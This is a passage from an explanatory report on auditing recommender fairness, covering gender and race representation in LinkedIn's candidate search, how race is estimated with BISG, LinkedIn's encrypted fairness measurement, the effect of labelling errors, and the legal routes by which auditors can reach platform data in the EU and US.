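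The paper's formal test instead compares the lists with the standard that LinkedIn reported in 2019. It uses MinSkew, the skew of whichever gender is worse represented, in 72 searches with 328 daily lists. At every cut-off, average MinSkew was significantly below LinkedIn's −0.011 (p < 0.001). For comparison, the last column of this table, calculated for this report, gives the average MinSkew of randomly ordered lists drawn from a large pool that is 40% women.

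| Places counted | Average MinSkew (95% interval) | Worse-off gender's share of its due | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −0.36 (−0.42 to −0.30) | 70% | −0.19 |
| 50 | −0.28 (−0.34 to −0.22) | 76% | −0.13 |
| 75 | −0.25 (−0.31 to −0.19) | 78% | −0.10 |
| 100 | −0.21 (−0.27 to −0.15) | 81% | −0.09 |

A random order would also fail the test, since one gender always falls slightly short of its target by chance. Failing is evidence that nothing was keeping the lists close to the target, but it is not by itself evidence of bias against women, because men were the worse-off gender in some searches. At least 34 of the 72 searches were general ones, for which outsiders cannot count the full pool.

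How much the first page matters depends on how recruiters work. Behzad and colleagues argue that people trust the top of a list and may never reach the third page. A study by researchers at three American universities, reported by HR Dive, found that recruiters do not blindly trust LinkedIn's ranking and usually double-check the results. But this does not help candidates who are missing from the page being checked.

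### How much imbalance the 2019 rule allows

Women could be somewhat underrepresented at the very top even if DetGreedy worked correctly, because it rounds each group's minimum down to a whole number. If 30% of the matching candidates are women, their minimum for the first three places is 0.9, which rounds down to zero.

| Women among matching candidates | First place by which a woman must appear | Minimum in top 10 | Minimum in top 25 | Lowest skew allowed in top 25 |
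|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1 | 2 | −0.22 |
| 20% | 5 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 30% | 4 | 3 | 7 | −0.07 |
| 40% | 3 | 4 | 10 | 0 |

In the version that Geyik and colleagues published, the rule compares candidates from different groups whenever no group is about to fall below its minimum, although Behzad and colleagues write that it never does. So if the men score higher and women are 30% of the pool, women get places 4, 7 and 10. This list passes LinkedIn's test at every position, but with the usual logarithmic weights, women receive only 23% of the exposure in the top ten.

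Because a ranking can't include a fraction of a candidate, the audit corrects for rounding, and women's skew at the top remained clearly negative after the correction. But the correction subtracts the skew of the nearest achievable share, which is stricter than LinkedIn's rule. With a 30% target and three places, the nearest achievable share is one woman, while DetGreedy allows a top three with no women.

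Further down the ranking, the rule allows little imbalance, because a group can never fall a whole candidate short of its share. At rank 100, the gap must therefore stay below one percentage point. If 30% of candidates were women and they received 70% of their share, the first page would have about five women, where the rule requires seven. Hidden candidates and wrong guesses about gender would make even a balanced list look uneven. By a rough calculation that assumes 5% of gender labels are wrong, these two problems and rounding would together produce a MinSkew of about −0.2 in the top 25 and −0.13 in the top 100. That accounts for a good part of the measured −0.36 and −0.21, but probably not all.

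### Is the rule still running?

Nobody outside LinkedIn knows whether it adjusts its rankings based on demographic groups. Behzad and colleagues infer from the narrowing gap that it "likely employs" some such adjustment, and in the shorter conference version they say their results suggest one. This inference is weak because the gap would narrow without any adjustment. A group's cumulative share always approaches its share of the whole list as more of the list is counted. One of the 12 pools has only 111 candidates, so the top 100 includes about nine tenths of the pool. In the general searches, the researchers used the first 200 candidates as the pool, so the gap at rank 200 is about zero by definition.

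The paper's appendix also compares the general searches with official figures on who holds each job in the United States. By this standard, women were under-represented near the top among software developers, civil engineers and construction managers, and men among human resources managers and interior designers. The gaps were much larger than those measured against the first 200 candidates. National figures may not fit New York, as the authors acknowledge. If they roughly fit, part of the imbalance arises before the final ranking, in who uses LinkedIn or whom retrieval selects. DetGreedy would preserve that part because its target is the gender mix of the matching candidates.

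Behzad and colleagues do not report how many of their lists met every gender's minimum at every position, which would have been the most direct comparison with LinkedIn's 95%. They do report the other headline measure, average MinSkew in the top 100, which was −0.21. If both teams used natural logarithms, LinkedIn's figure from before the rule, −0.259, is close to the audit's and lies inside its 95% interval. If LinkedIn used base 10, its figures convert to −0.60 before the rule and −0.03 after it, and the audit's result falls between them.

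The audit therefore contradicts the idea that Recruiter Lite lists still meet the standard LinkedIn announced in 2019. It does not contradict the results of the 2018 test, which was run years earlier on the full product, and it is not evidence for or against LinkedIn's claim that the rule left recruiters' messages unchanged. LinkedIn may have dropped the rule, changed its target, or kept it only in the more expensive full product.

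LinkedIn may have changed its fairness standard. Its later framework, *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (2023), includes a case study that tests for predictive parity, which roughly means that a given score should predict the same outcome for women and men. A ranking can pass this test and still place few women at the top if women's scores are lower and the scores are accurate. The case study covered a different product, which suggests similar profiles, so it does not show which standard candidate search uses now. LinkedIn has also described a notice that tells recruiters when a group is under-represented in their results, but Behzad and colleagues never saw one.

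LinkedIn does not appear to have answered the audit publicly. In late 2025 it did respond to a related complaint from women who said their posts reached more people after they made their profiles look male. According to Business Report (2025), LinkedIn's head of responsible AI, Sakshi Jain, said that changing the gender on a profile does not affect how a member's content appears in search or the feed. Social Media Today's *Does LinkedIn’s algorithm promote male profiles over female?* also quotes her as saying that unequal reach "doesn't automatically imply unfair treatment or bias". The same is true of candidate search, but LinkedIn chose equal representation as its goal there, so the lists can be judged against that goal whatever caused them to miss it.

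### No clear pattern by race

LinkedIn's 2019 paper contained no claims about race, so Behzad and colleagues had no earlier figures to check. They compared non-Hispanic White candidates with everyone else because their method of guessing race from names was too unreliable for more specific groups.

In the top 25 results of the narrow searches, White candidates did slightly better than they would have in a random order, with a gap of 1.9 points instead of 3.8. In the top 100 they did worse, with a gap of 7.4 points compared with 3.8 for a random order. Among the eight searches chosen for having few hidden candidates, some favoured White candidates and some favoured other candidates. White candidates were under-represented in nearly all the general searches relative to national workforce figures, but this could easily reflect New York's population. The auditors consider MinSkew too sensitive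 to labelling errors to use for race and draw no firm conclusion.

They note that racial gaps also tended to shrink further down the lists. They suggest that LinkedIn might be adjusting for race, or that the groups might have similar scores. The second explanation applies equally to gender.

### Who is still there the next day

Repeating the searches let the researchers measure something that LinkedIn's paper did not cover, which is how long candidates stay near the top. They define a group's churn as the fraction of its members in the top k on one day who are no longer there on a later day. These are the averages for the first page:

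| Days between the two searches | General, women | General, men | Narrow, women | Narrow, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 34% | 45% | 38% |
| 2 | 65% | 59% | 56% | 53% |
| 3 | 77% | 68% | 69% | 63% |
| 4 | 81% | 73% | 71% | 66% |

Churn is high for everyone. After four days, most people on the first page have been replaced, although random lists would replace even more, about 89%. In a statistical model of 48 searches that adjusts for days elapsed, women's churn was 7.1 percentage points higher than men's in the top 25 (p = 0.001) and 3.7 points higher in the top 50 (p = 0.006). There was no detectable gender difference in the top 75 or top 100, and none between the racial groups at any depth.

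Whether this turnover is unfair is less clear. Suppose ten women are on the first page, four drop out overnight and four other women replace them. Women as a group have lost nothing, and the attention is spread over more of them. Under amortized fairness, which is assessed over many lists together, high turnover can be an advantage. It is a drawback for individual women if recruiters return to the same search and contact people they have seen several times, but how often they do so is unknown. If men also replaced some of the women, the first page would become more male over the week, but that would show up as a falling share of women and not only as turnover.

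The difference in position may also explain the difference in churn. A candidate in 24th place needs to fall only two places to leave the first page, far fewer than one in 3rd place. If women on the first page tend to rank lower, more of them will drop out even when everyone's rank is equally unstable. Behzad and colleagues ruled out another explanation, that smaller groups have higher churn, but did not compare women and men who started at the same rank. They also could not tell whether a candidate disappeared because of a reshuffle or because an employer had hired them.

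### Outcomes without causes

LinkedIn's relevance score combines estimates of whether a candidate is qualified and whether the candidate will respond to a recruiter. The second estimate is one possible source of the gap. MIT Technology Review's *LinkedIn’s job-matching AI was biased. The company’s solution?* (2021) reports that LinkedIn had found its matching algorithms referring more men than women, partly because they ranked people by how likely they were to apply or respond, and men tend to seek new jobs more actively. LinkedIn built a second program to counteract this. The 2025 lists are consistent with the same mechanism, but also with differences in women's and men's experience or in what they write on their profiles.

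An experiment with invented candidates, identical except for their names, could separate some of these causes. Behzad and colleagues tried to create such profiles, but LinkedIn's spam detection and identity checks stopped them. Artificial users are easier to create on platforms where auditors study what a viewer sees. After caregivers in Kyrgyzstan raised concerns about what children were being shown, *Empire Amplifier* (2026) used programs that imitate YouTube viewers with different characteristics and record the videos recommended to them. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) replaces these simpler programs with AI agents that assess each item before reacting. According to the paper, a study of real users cannot establish what the same person would have seen with a different profile or history.

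The choice of comparison can reverse an audit's conclusion. Duskin and colleagues (2024), whose work *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) summarises, created artificial Twitter accounts and let some of them grow their networks by following the site's suggestions. The accounts that ignored the suggestions ended up with more homogeneous networks than those that followed them. An auditor who examined only the accounts that followed suggestions could have blamed the recommender for homogeneity it was reducing. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), whom Behzad and colleagues cite, also made a comparison, between Twitter's algorithmic and chronological feeds, in a randomised study of 243 users and more than 800,000 tweets. The algorithmic feed showed fewer news items, but they were slightly more reliable and less ideologically extreme.

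Provider fairness takes another form on shopping sites, where the operator may also be a seller. The news organisation The Markup collected Amazon listings and trained a model to imitate Amazon's ranking, to find out which features mattered. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) repeats this audit. Whether the product's brand was Amazon had the most influence, followed by reviews. Because a critic could choose another imitation model and get a different explanation, the paper also applies a method that examines Amazon's rankings directly. This method also put the Amazon brand first, and it found signs that a product from another brand ranks higher when Amazon sells it than when an outside merchant sells the same item. Comparing the same item rules out differences in the product itself, but price and delivery time could still differ.

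None of these observational audits measures how much a remedy would hurt the operator's business. Balancing LinkedIn's first page would mean moving a few candidates in each search, and the audit's data are enough to count them. But the lists do not include the candidates' scores, the recruiters' messages or the eventual hires, so they cannot show whether recruiters would be worse off. The only published evidence on that point for candidate search is still LinkedIn's own three-week test from 2018.

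## Why deployed recommenders are hard to audit

The people who build recommenders have the scores and logs that outside auditors lack, but they also find it hard to judge whether their systems are fair. *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (Yan, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) draws on 2022 interviews with 11 of these engineers and researchers at seven companies, each with more than a billion customers a year.

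### Fairness work inside seven companies

All 11 interviewees spent at most a tenth of their time on fairness and more than half on building and checking models. Each company had a dedicated fairness team, but it typically joined a project only after a model had gone live for testing, when changes are harder to make. Most interviewees could decide for themselves whether to act on the fairness team's advice. One said that engineers would normally remove a single feature if the team asked, but that a request involving a lot of work needed broader discussion.

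Interviewees found fairness hard to define even when the law set the goal, because there was no standard way to reach it. Published measures seldom fitted their systems, and interviewees usually started with measures from earlier projects and wrote more than five new ones for each system. Half had trouble reusing colleagues' old measures because the code was not explained well enough. As a result, two teams at one company can mean different things when they call their systems fair.

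Some interviewees had to consider thousands of groups. Two genders, six racial categories, seven age ranges and fifty states alone make 4,200 combinations. If an engineer tested each combination at the usual 5% significance level, about 210 would look unfair by chance even if the system had no gaps between groups.

The interviewees also had no agreed procedure for choosing between the interests of users, sellers and advertisers. Even when goals did not conflict, they had to divide limited time between them. One person, for example, had to keep outcomes equal for job seekers in one region while checking that advertisers in several other regions followed different local rules.

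A recommender also keeps changing while engineers examine it. They could not predict how people would respond to a new model, so they expected to find some problems only after launch. This made them wary of using published fairness methods on live systems. "If the model performance drops a lot, it is a disaster," one said. The caution is understandable, but it also keeps companies from measuring how much performance they would lose by using these methods.

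Communication with the fairness teams was often poor. Their advice sometimes referred to outdated designs or used terms that the engineers did not know. Legal teams, by contrast, joined early and gave clear answers with reasons, which the engineers appreciated even when the answer was no.

Other researchers describe similar problems with choosing a measure. Smith and Beattie (2022), in *RecSys Fairness Metrics*, list decisions such as whether to compare users or providers, groups or individuals, and which stage of the system to measure. A team in a hurry may "just choose one" measure. Smith, Beattie and Cramer (2023), in *Scoping Fairness Objectives and Identifying Fairness Metrics for Recommender Systems*, arranged the published measures in a kind of decision tree and tried it out in 15 interviews. Beattie, Taber and Cramer (2022), in *Challenges in Translating Research to Practice for Evaluating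 Fairness and Bias*, write that few ethical guidelines explain how to apply them in a real product. They add that practitioners are often not experts in fairness and may pick measures that do not suit their system.

Samples of 11 and 15 people can show that a problem exists but not how common it is. If a fifth of these engineers face a problem, 11 randomly chosen interviews have a 91% chance of including at least one of them. If only one in twenty faces it, the chance is 43%. The unanimous answer about time is stronger evidence because, from a random sample, it would imply that at least three quarters of these engineers spend a tenth of their time or less on fairness.

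The sample was not random, because Yan and colleagues recruited partly through their own contacts. People who care about fairness were probably also more willing to talk, so the true figure for time may be even lower. Yan and colleagues did not interview anyone from the fairness teams, who might explain the poor communication differently. Companies may also have reorganised this work since 2022.

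### Estimating race from a name and a postcode

Auditing a recommender for fairness between groups requires knowing who belongs to which group. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have stated their race or ethnicity in a voluntary survey. If these members were spread evenly, a list of 25 candidates would include one or two people whose race is known. A test that compares neighbours in a ranking could use only about 0.36% of pairs, because it requires both people's race.

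LinkedIn also cannot assume that the 6% resemble everyone else, because they chose to answer. Its team tried to correct for this statistically. The corrected estimates had the right direction, but their size was unreliable, and each new system would have needed its own correction.

LinkedIn therefore estimates race with BISG (Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding), which Meta also uses for housing ads. BISG combines two public tables from the 2010 US census. One gives the racial make-up of people with each common surname, and the other gives the share of each racial group that lives in each postcode area. For surname s, area g and race r,

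P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σᵣ P(r | s) × P(g | r)

where the sum covers six categories: White, Black, Hispanic, Asian or Pacific Islander, Native American, and multiple races.

Suppose 60% of the people with the accountant's surname are White and 40% are Black. Her postcode area is home to 2 in every 100,000 White Americans and 9 in every 100,000 Black Americans. Multiplying gives 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 for White and 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 for Black, so BISG estimates a 25% probability that she is White and a 75% probability that she is Black, up from 40% based on her surname alone.

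The BISG formula assumes that, within each racial group, surname and location are unrelated. This is often false, for example where people from one country have settled in the same few cities. Osoba and colleagues compared BISG with the survey answers and found it informative but imperfect. Adding first names did not meaningfully improve it. Leaving out location slightly improved the overall fit but made the estimates worse for smaller groups.

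### LinkedIn's encrypted measurement

Keeping a table of members and their probable races would be dangerous because someone could steal it or use it to discriminate. LinkedIn designed its system so that no employee can see a member's identity, estimated race and test results together. The responsible-AI team estimates race, while the product team has the results to be tested, such as the NDCG of each member's recommendations.

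1. The responsible-AI team adds noise to the survey answers. It keeps each answer with a probability of 94.7% and otherwise replaces it with one of the other five categories at random, so that no record reveals for certain what a member answered.
2. It combines these answers with BISG estimates and slightly lowers the highest probabilities, mostly those above 0.825. Otherwise, near-certain values would give away which members had answered the survey.
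3. Each team encrypts its list of member IDs with its own secret key, and then adds its encryption to the other team's list. The result is the same whichever key comes first, so a member's ID looks identical in both lists after two rounds. The responsible-AI team can match the lists without reading the IDs, which it then deletes.
4. The product team encrypts its test results in a way that still allows addition and multiplication by a known number. The responsible-AI team multiplies each encrypted result by the member's probability of belonging to a group, then adds up the products.
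5. The product team decrypts only the totals and calculates each group's average. If pᵢ is member i's probability of belonging to the group and vᵢ is the member's result, the average is Σ pᵢvᵢ / Σ pᵢ. The accountant thus counts as a quarter of a White member and three quarters of a Black one.
6. The teams repeat the calculation on about 1,000 random resamples of the data to get a confidence interval for each group.

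Osoba and colleagues report two tests of live products. In the first, they compared Black, Hispanic and Native American members with everyone else in a system that ranks members. They checked whether, when two neighbours in the ranking came from different groups, the lower one tended to be more relevant. They found no significant sign of this in the top six places. In the second, they compared the NDCG of recommendations for users in all six racial categories, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

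These results are only partly reassuring because the paper gives no group averages or interval widths, so outsiders cannot tell how large a gap the tests could have missed. LinkedIn also counts a disparity only when confidence intervals do not overlap. For two independent groups measured with equal precision, that requires a gap about 40% larger than an ordinary test of the difference would need. Some strictness is reasonable because six groups produce 15 pairs to compare, but it makes real gaps easier to miss. The intervals also do not account for errors in the race estimates.

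In the second test, every group's NDCG was less than 80% of the average for the full test data, which should be impossible if the groups make up the same population. The likely reason is that the members LinkedIn tested were quite different from the users it serves. It had to exclude everyone outside the United States and, because of local privacy laws, residents of some states.

The team ran the first test on artificial data with known answers to validate the encryption. The results were correct to within 0.0003, so the encrypted arithmetic works. The test does not validate the race estimates, which are the weaker part of the method.

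### How wrong labels distort a gap

Suppose two groups of equal size have average exposures of 10 and 8, so the true gap is 2. If an auditor mislabels a random 15% of each group as the other, the first labelled group averages 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × 8 = 9.7 and the second averages 8.3, so the measured gap is 1.4. The table shows this and other cases.

| Labelling errors | Measured gap |
|---|---|
| None | 2.00 |
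| 15% of each group, at random | 1.40 |
| 28% of each group, at random | 0.88 |
| 15% of each group, at random, when the second group is only 10% of people | 0.73 |
| A quarter of the second group, those with the most exposure | 2.40 |
| A quarter of the second group, those with the least exposure | 0.00 |

Random errors in group labels shrink the measured gap between groups more when one group is small, because a larger share of the people labelled as the minority actually belong to the majority. In the fourth case, that share is 61%.

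Errors that are not random can make the measured gap too large or too small. In the last two cases, the auditor puts a quarter of the second group into the first and makes no other mistakes. The measured gap is too large if the misplaced people have an exposure of 9.5 and the rest of their group 7.5, but it disappears if they have 5 and the rest have 9. Such errors are likely with BISG because it will often misclassify Black members in mostly White neighbourhoods as White, and where people live can also affect which vacancies or candidates a recommender shows.

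LinkedIn's use of probabilities avoids forcing each person into one group, but it does not stop the measured gap from shrinking. Suppose BISG accurately gives half of the people an 85% probability of belonging to the first group and the other half 15%, and the two halves have average exposures of 9.7 and 8.3. Weighting everyone by probability gives group averages of 9.49 and 8.51, a gap of 0.98. Labelling each person with the more likely group would give a gap of 1.4. Weighting is accurate only if exposure does not differ by race among people with the same estimate. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that vague estimates pull measured gaps towards zero.

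Several corrections exist, each with its own assumption:

- If errors are random and the groups equal in size, dividing by one minus twice the error rate restores the true gap: 1.4 / 0.7 = 2. This also magnifies the random noise, so the auditor needs about twice as many people for the same precision at a 15% error rate, and five times as many at 28%.
- An auditor can measure how exposure rises with the estimated probability. In the example, it rises by 1.4 as the probability rises by 0.7, which again gives a gap of 2. This is accurate if name and location affect exposure only through race.
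- When neither assumption holds exactly, the weighted gap (0.98) and the one from this second method (2) can serve as lower and upper limits. The true gap lies between them if the probabilities are accurate and two things are true on average. Members of the better-off group must get more exposure than others with the same estimate, and within each group people with higher estimates must get more exposure.
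- A sample of people whose race is known can reveal the errors directly, provided that it resembles the population. LinkedIn's 6% may not.

### Getting data out of a closed system

Outsiders first have to obtain recommendation lists that they can label this way. The main methods for doing so differ in what auditors can establish with them, in cost and in legal risk.

| Method | What it can establish | Cost | Legal and practical risk |
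|---|---|---|---|
| Scraping: copying results automatically | Who appears where in real lists | An account, software and labour | The site may sue for breach of contract or block the account; privacy law applies to copied profiles |
| Test accounts | Whether changing one trait changes the list | Creating accounts and keeping them active | Sites usually ban fake accounts and try to detect them |
| Data donation: volunteers share what they see | What real people received | Recruiting and often paying volunteers | The site may block the tool; other people's data may be included |
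| Company interfaces | Whatever the company offers, such as public posts or ad statistics | Usually low, or the price of ads | Low, but the company can restrict or close the interface |
| Privileged access | In principle everything, including scores and experiments | Months of negotiation, secure computers | Low, but confidentiality terms may limit publication |

US case law on scraping is mixed. In 2022 an appeals court found that copying public LinkedIn profiles probably did not violate the federal anti-hacking law, but a lower court later held that the company copying them had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The first ruling gives little protection to auditors of candidate search, because candidate search requires a login and a subscription.

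Test accounts allow the cleanest comparisons, but they are a poor way to measure performance because a program that imitates a person has no real preferences. They can show that two profiles get different vacancies, but not which vacancies would have better suited real people with those profiles.

Data donation captures real people's lists, but it suits user fairness better than provider fairness. To measure the exposure of job candidates, researchers would need donations from recruiters, who have little reason to share their searches. Recruiting enough volunteers can also be expensive. If researchers compare two equal groups in which about 20% of people get a useful recommendation, with one result per person, they need about 6,100 volunteers to distinguish a gap of two percentage points from noise. At $20 each, those volunteers would cost more than $120,000, though fewer would be needed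 if each contributed many lists. Platforms can also block such projects. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers at New York University whose browser extension collected the ads that volunteers saw.

Researchers could measure part of the loss from Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) through its advertiser interface, because advertisers see their own costs. They cannot do this for a feed or a candidate search, where only the operator records engagement and hires.

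Of the methods in the table, only privileged access can provide the operator's own measure of performance, but the degree of access varies widely. Guidehouse, Meta's reviewer, saw only totals. Airbnb gave an outside partner a larger role. According to Osoba and colleagues, the partner estimates guests' race so that Airbnb can measure racial gaps in how often hosts accept bookings.

### What the law lets outsiders see

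To estimate how much fairness reduces a deployed system's performance, an outsider needs logs of what the system showed to whom, group labels, and the results of an experiment that changed how fair the recommendation lists were. No law in the EU or the United States guarantees outsiders access to all three.

| Legal route | Exposure logs | Group labels | Experiment results |
|---|---|---|---|
| US discrimination lawsuits | Parties to the case, if the court orders it | Same, if labels exist | Same, if an experiment exists |
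| EU rules on sensitive data for bias tests | No | The company only | No |
| EU yearly platform audits | The auditor only | The auditor only, if labels exist | The auditor only |
| EU access to public data | No | No | No |
| EU access to restricted data | On request | On request, if the platform has them | On request, if the platform ran the experiment |

In the United States, the most relevant legal idea is disparate impact, which means a practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without good reason, even if nobody intended to discriminate. The government's case against Meta relied partly on it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority. The order did not repeal the statutes, so workers can still sue over hiring systems, and a court can order the defendant to hand over data. But plaintiffs need a plausible case before they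 see any logs, and courts often keep the data confidential. Weaker federal enforcement also gives companies less reason to measure gaps between groups, since the results could become evidence against them.

EU data protection law treats race, religion, health and sexual orientation as special categories that companies may process only on specific grounds. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, provides a ground for detecting and correcting bias. A company may use it only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also protect the sensitive data, prevent other parties from accessing them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. Gender and age are not special categories, so these restrictions do not apply to comparisons between women and men.

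The amendment makes internal tests easier but does not require them for most recommenders. The AI Act classes many recruitment systems as high-risk and imposes stricter duties on them, but those duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The EU's AI Office will supervise AI systems built into very large platforms and can inspect them and demand information, but independent researchers do not get the same access.

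The Digital Services Act (DSA) comes closer to what researchers need. It imposes extra duties on platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, including LinkedIn, Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, TikTok and X. Under Article 37, each must pay for an independent audit every year and give the auditor the necessary data. The auditor checks whether the platform has met its obligations under the act, which include assessing risks to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. Neither the platform nor the auditor has to estimate how much a fairer ranking would reduce performance, and platforms can remove confidential information from the published report.

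Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers two ways to get platform data, described in *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) by the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán. They can ask a platform directly for publicly accessible data, such as public posts. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing this kind of access. For restricted data, a national regulator must approve the researchers and their project before sending the platform a formal request.

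The second route could supply much of the data needed to estimate the trade-off. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which sets out the procedure, gives examples of data that researchers can request, including records of what individual users saw and did, data used to personalise recommendations, and A/B test results. A researcher could therefore request a company's unpublished tests of fairness rules, including rules it abandoned because they reduced performance too much. Commercial concerns do not automatically justify a refusal, although the regulator may require researchers to work in a secure environment.

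Group labels are especially hard for auditors to obtain. A platform can object that the requested data do not exist, and most platforms have never asked their users about race. The regulation allows platforms to share sensitive data with approved researchers, but the AI Act's new provision bars other parties from data that a company processes for bias testing. How the two rules fit together is untested. The AI Act also requires companies to delete the labels after each test, as LinkedIn already does in the United States. This protects members but leaves auditors no labels to request. BISG cannot supply the missing labels in Europe, because it depends on US census tables and European countries record ethnicity in different ways or not at all. Researchers can ask for the results of past experiments, but the regulation does not mention any power to make a platform run a new one.

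The procedure has also been slow. One team applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened, and received an answer on 19 February 2026, about 80 working days later. According to DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), the application failed on five of seven counts. Among other things, the team had not sufficiently demonstrated its independence from commercial interests or its ability to keep the data secure. Even after approval, the platform can ask for changes or mediation and, in Ireland, may be able to appeal, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq.

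Researchers had filed almost 50 requests for restricted data by 20 May 2026, but none had yet obtained access, according to a European Commission official cited in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026). The official said the process was improving. *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (European Commission, 2026) reports that the Commission and national regulators met the platforms on 19 May to prepare for the first requests.
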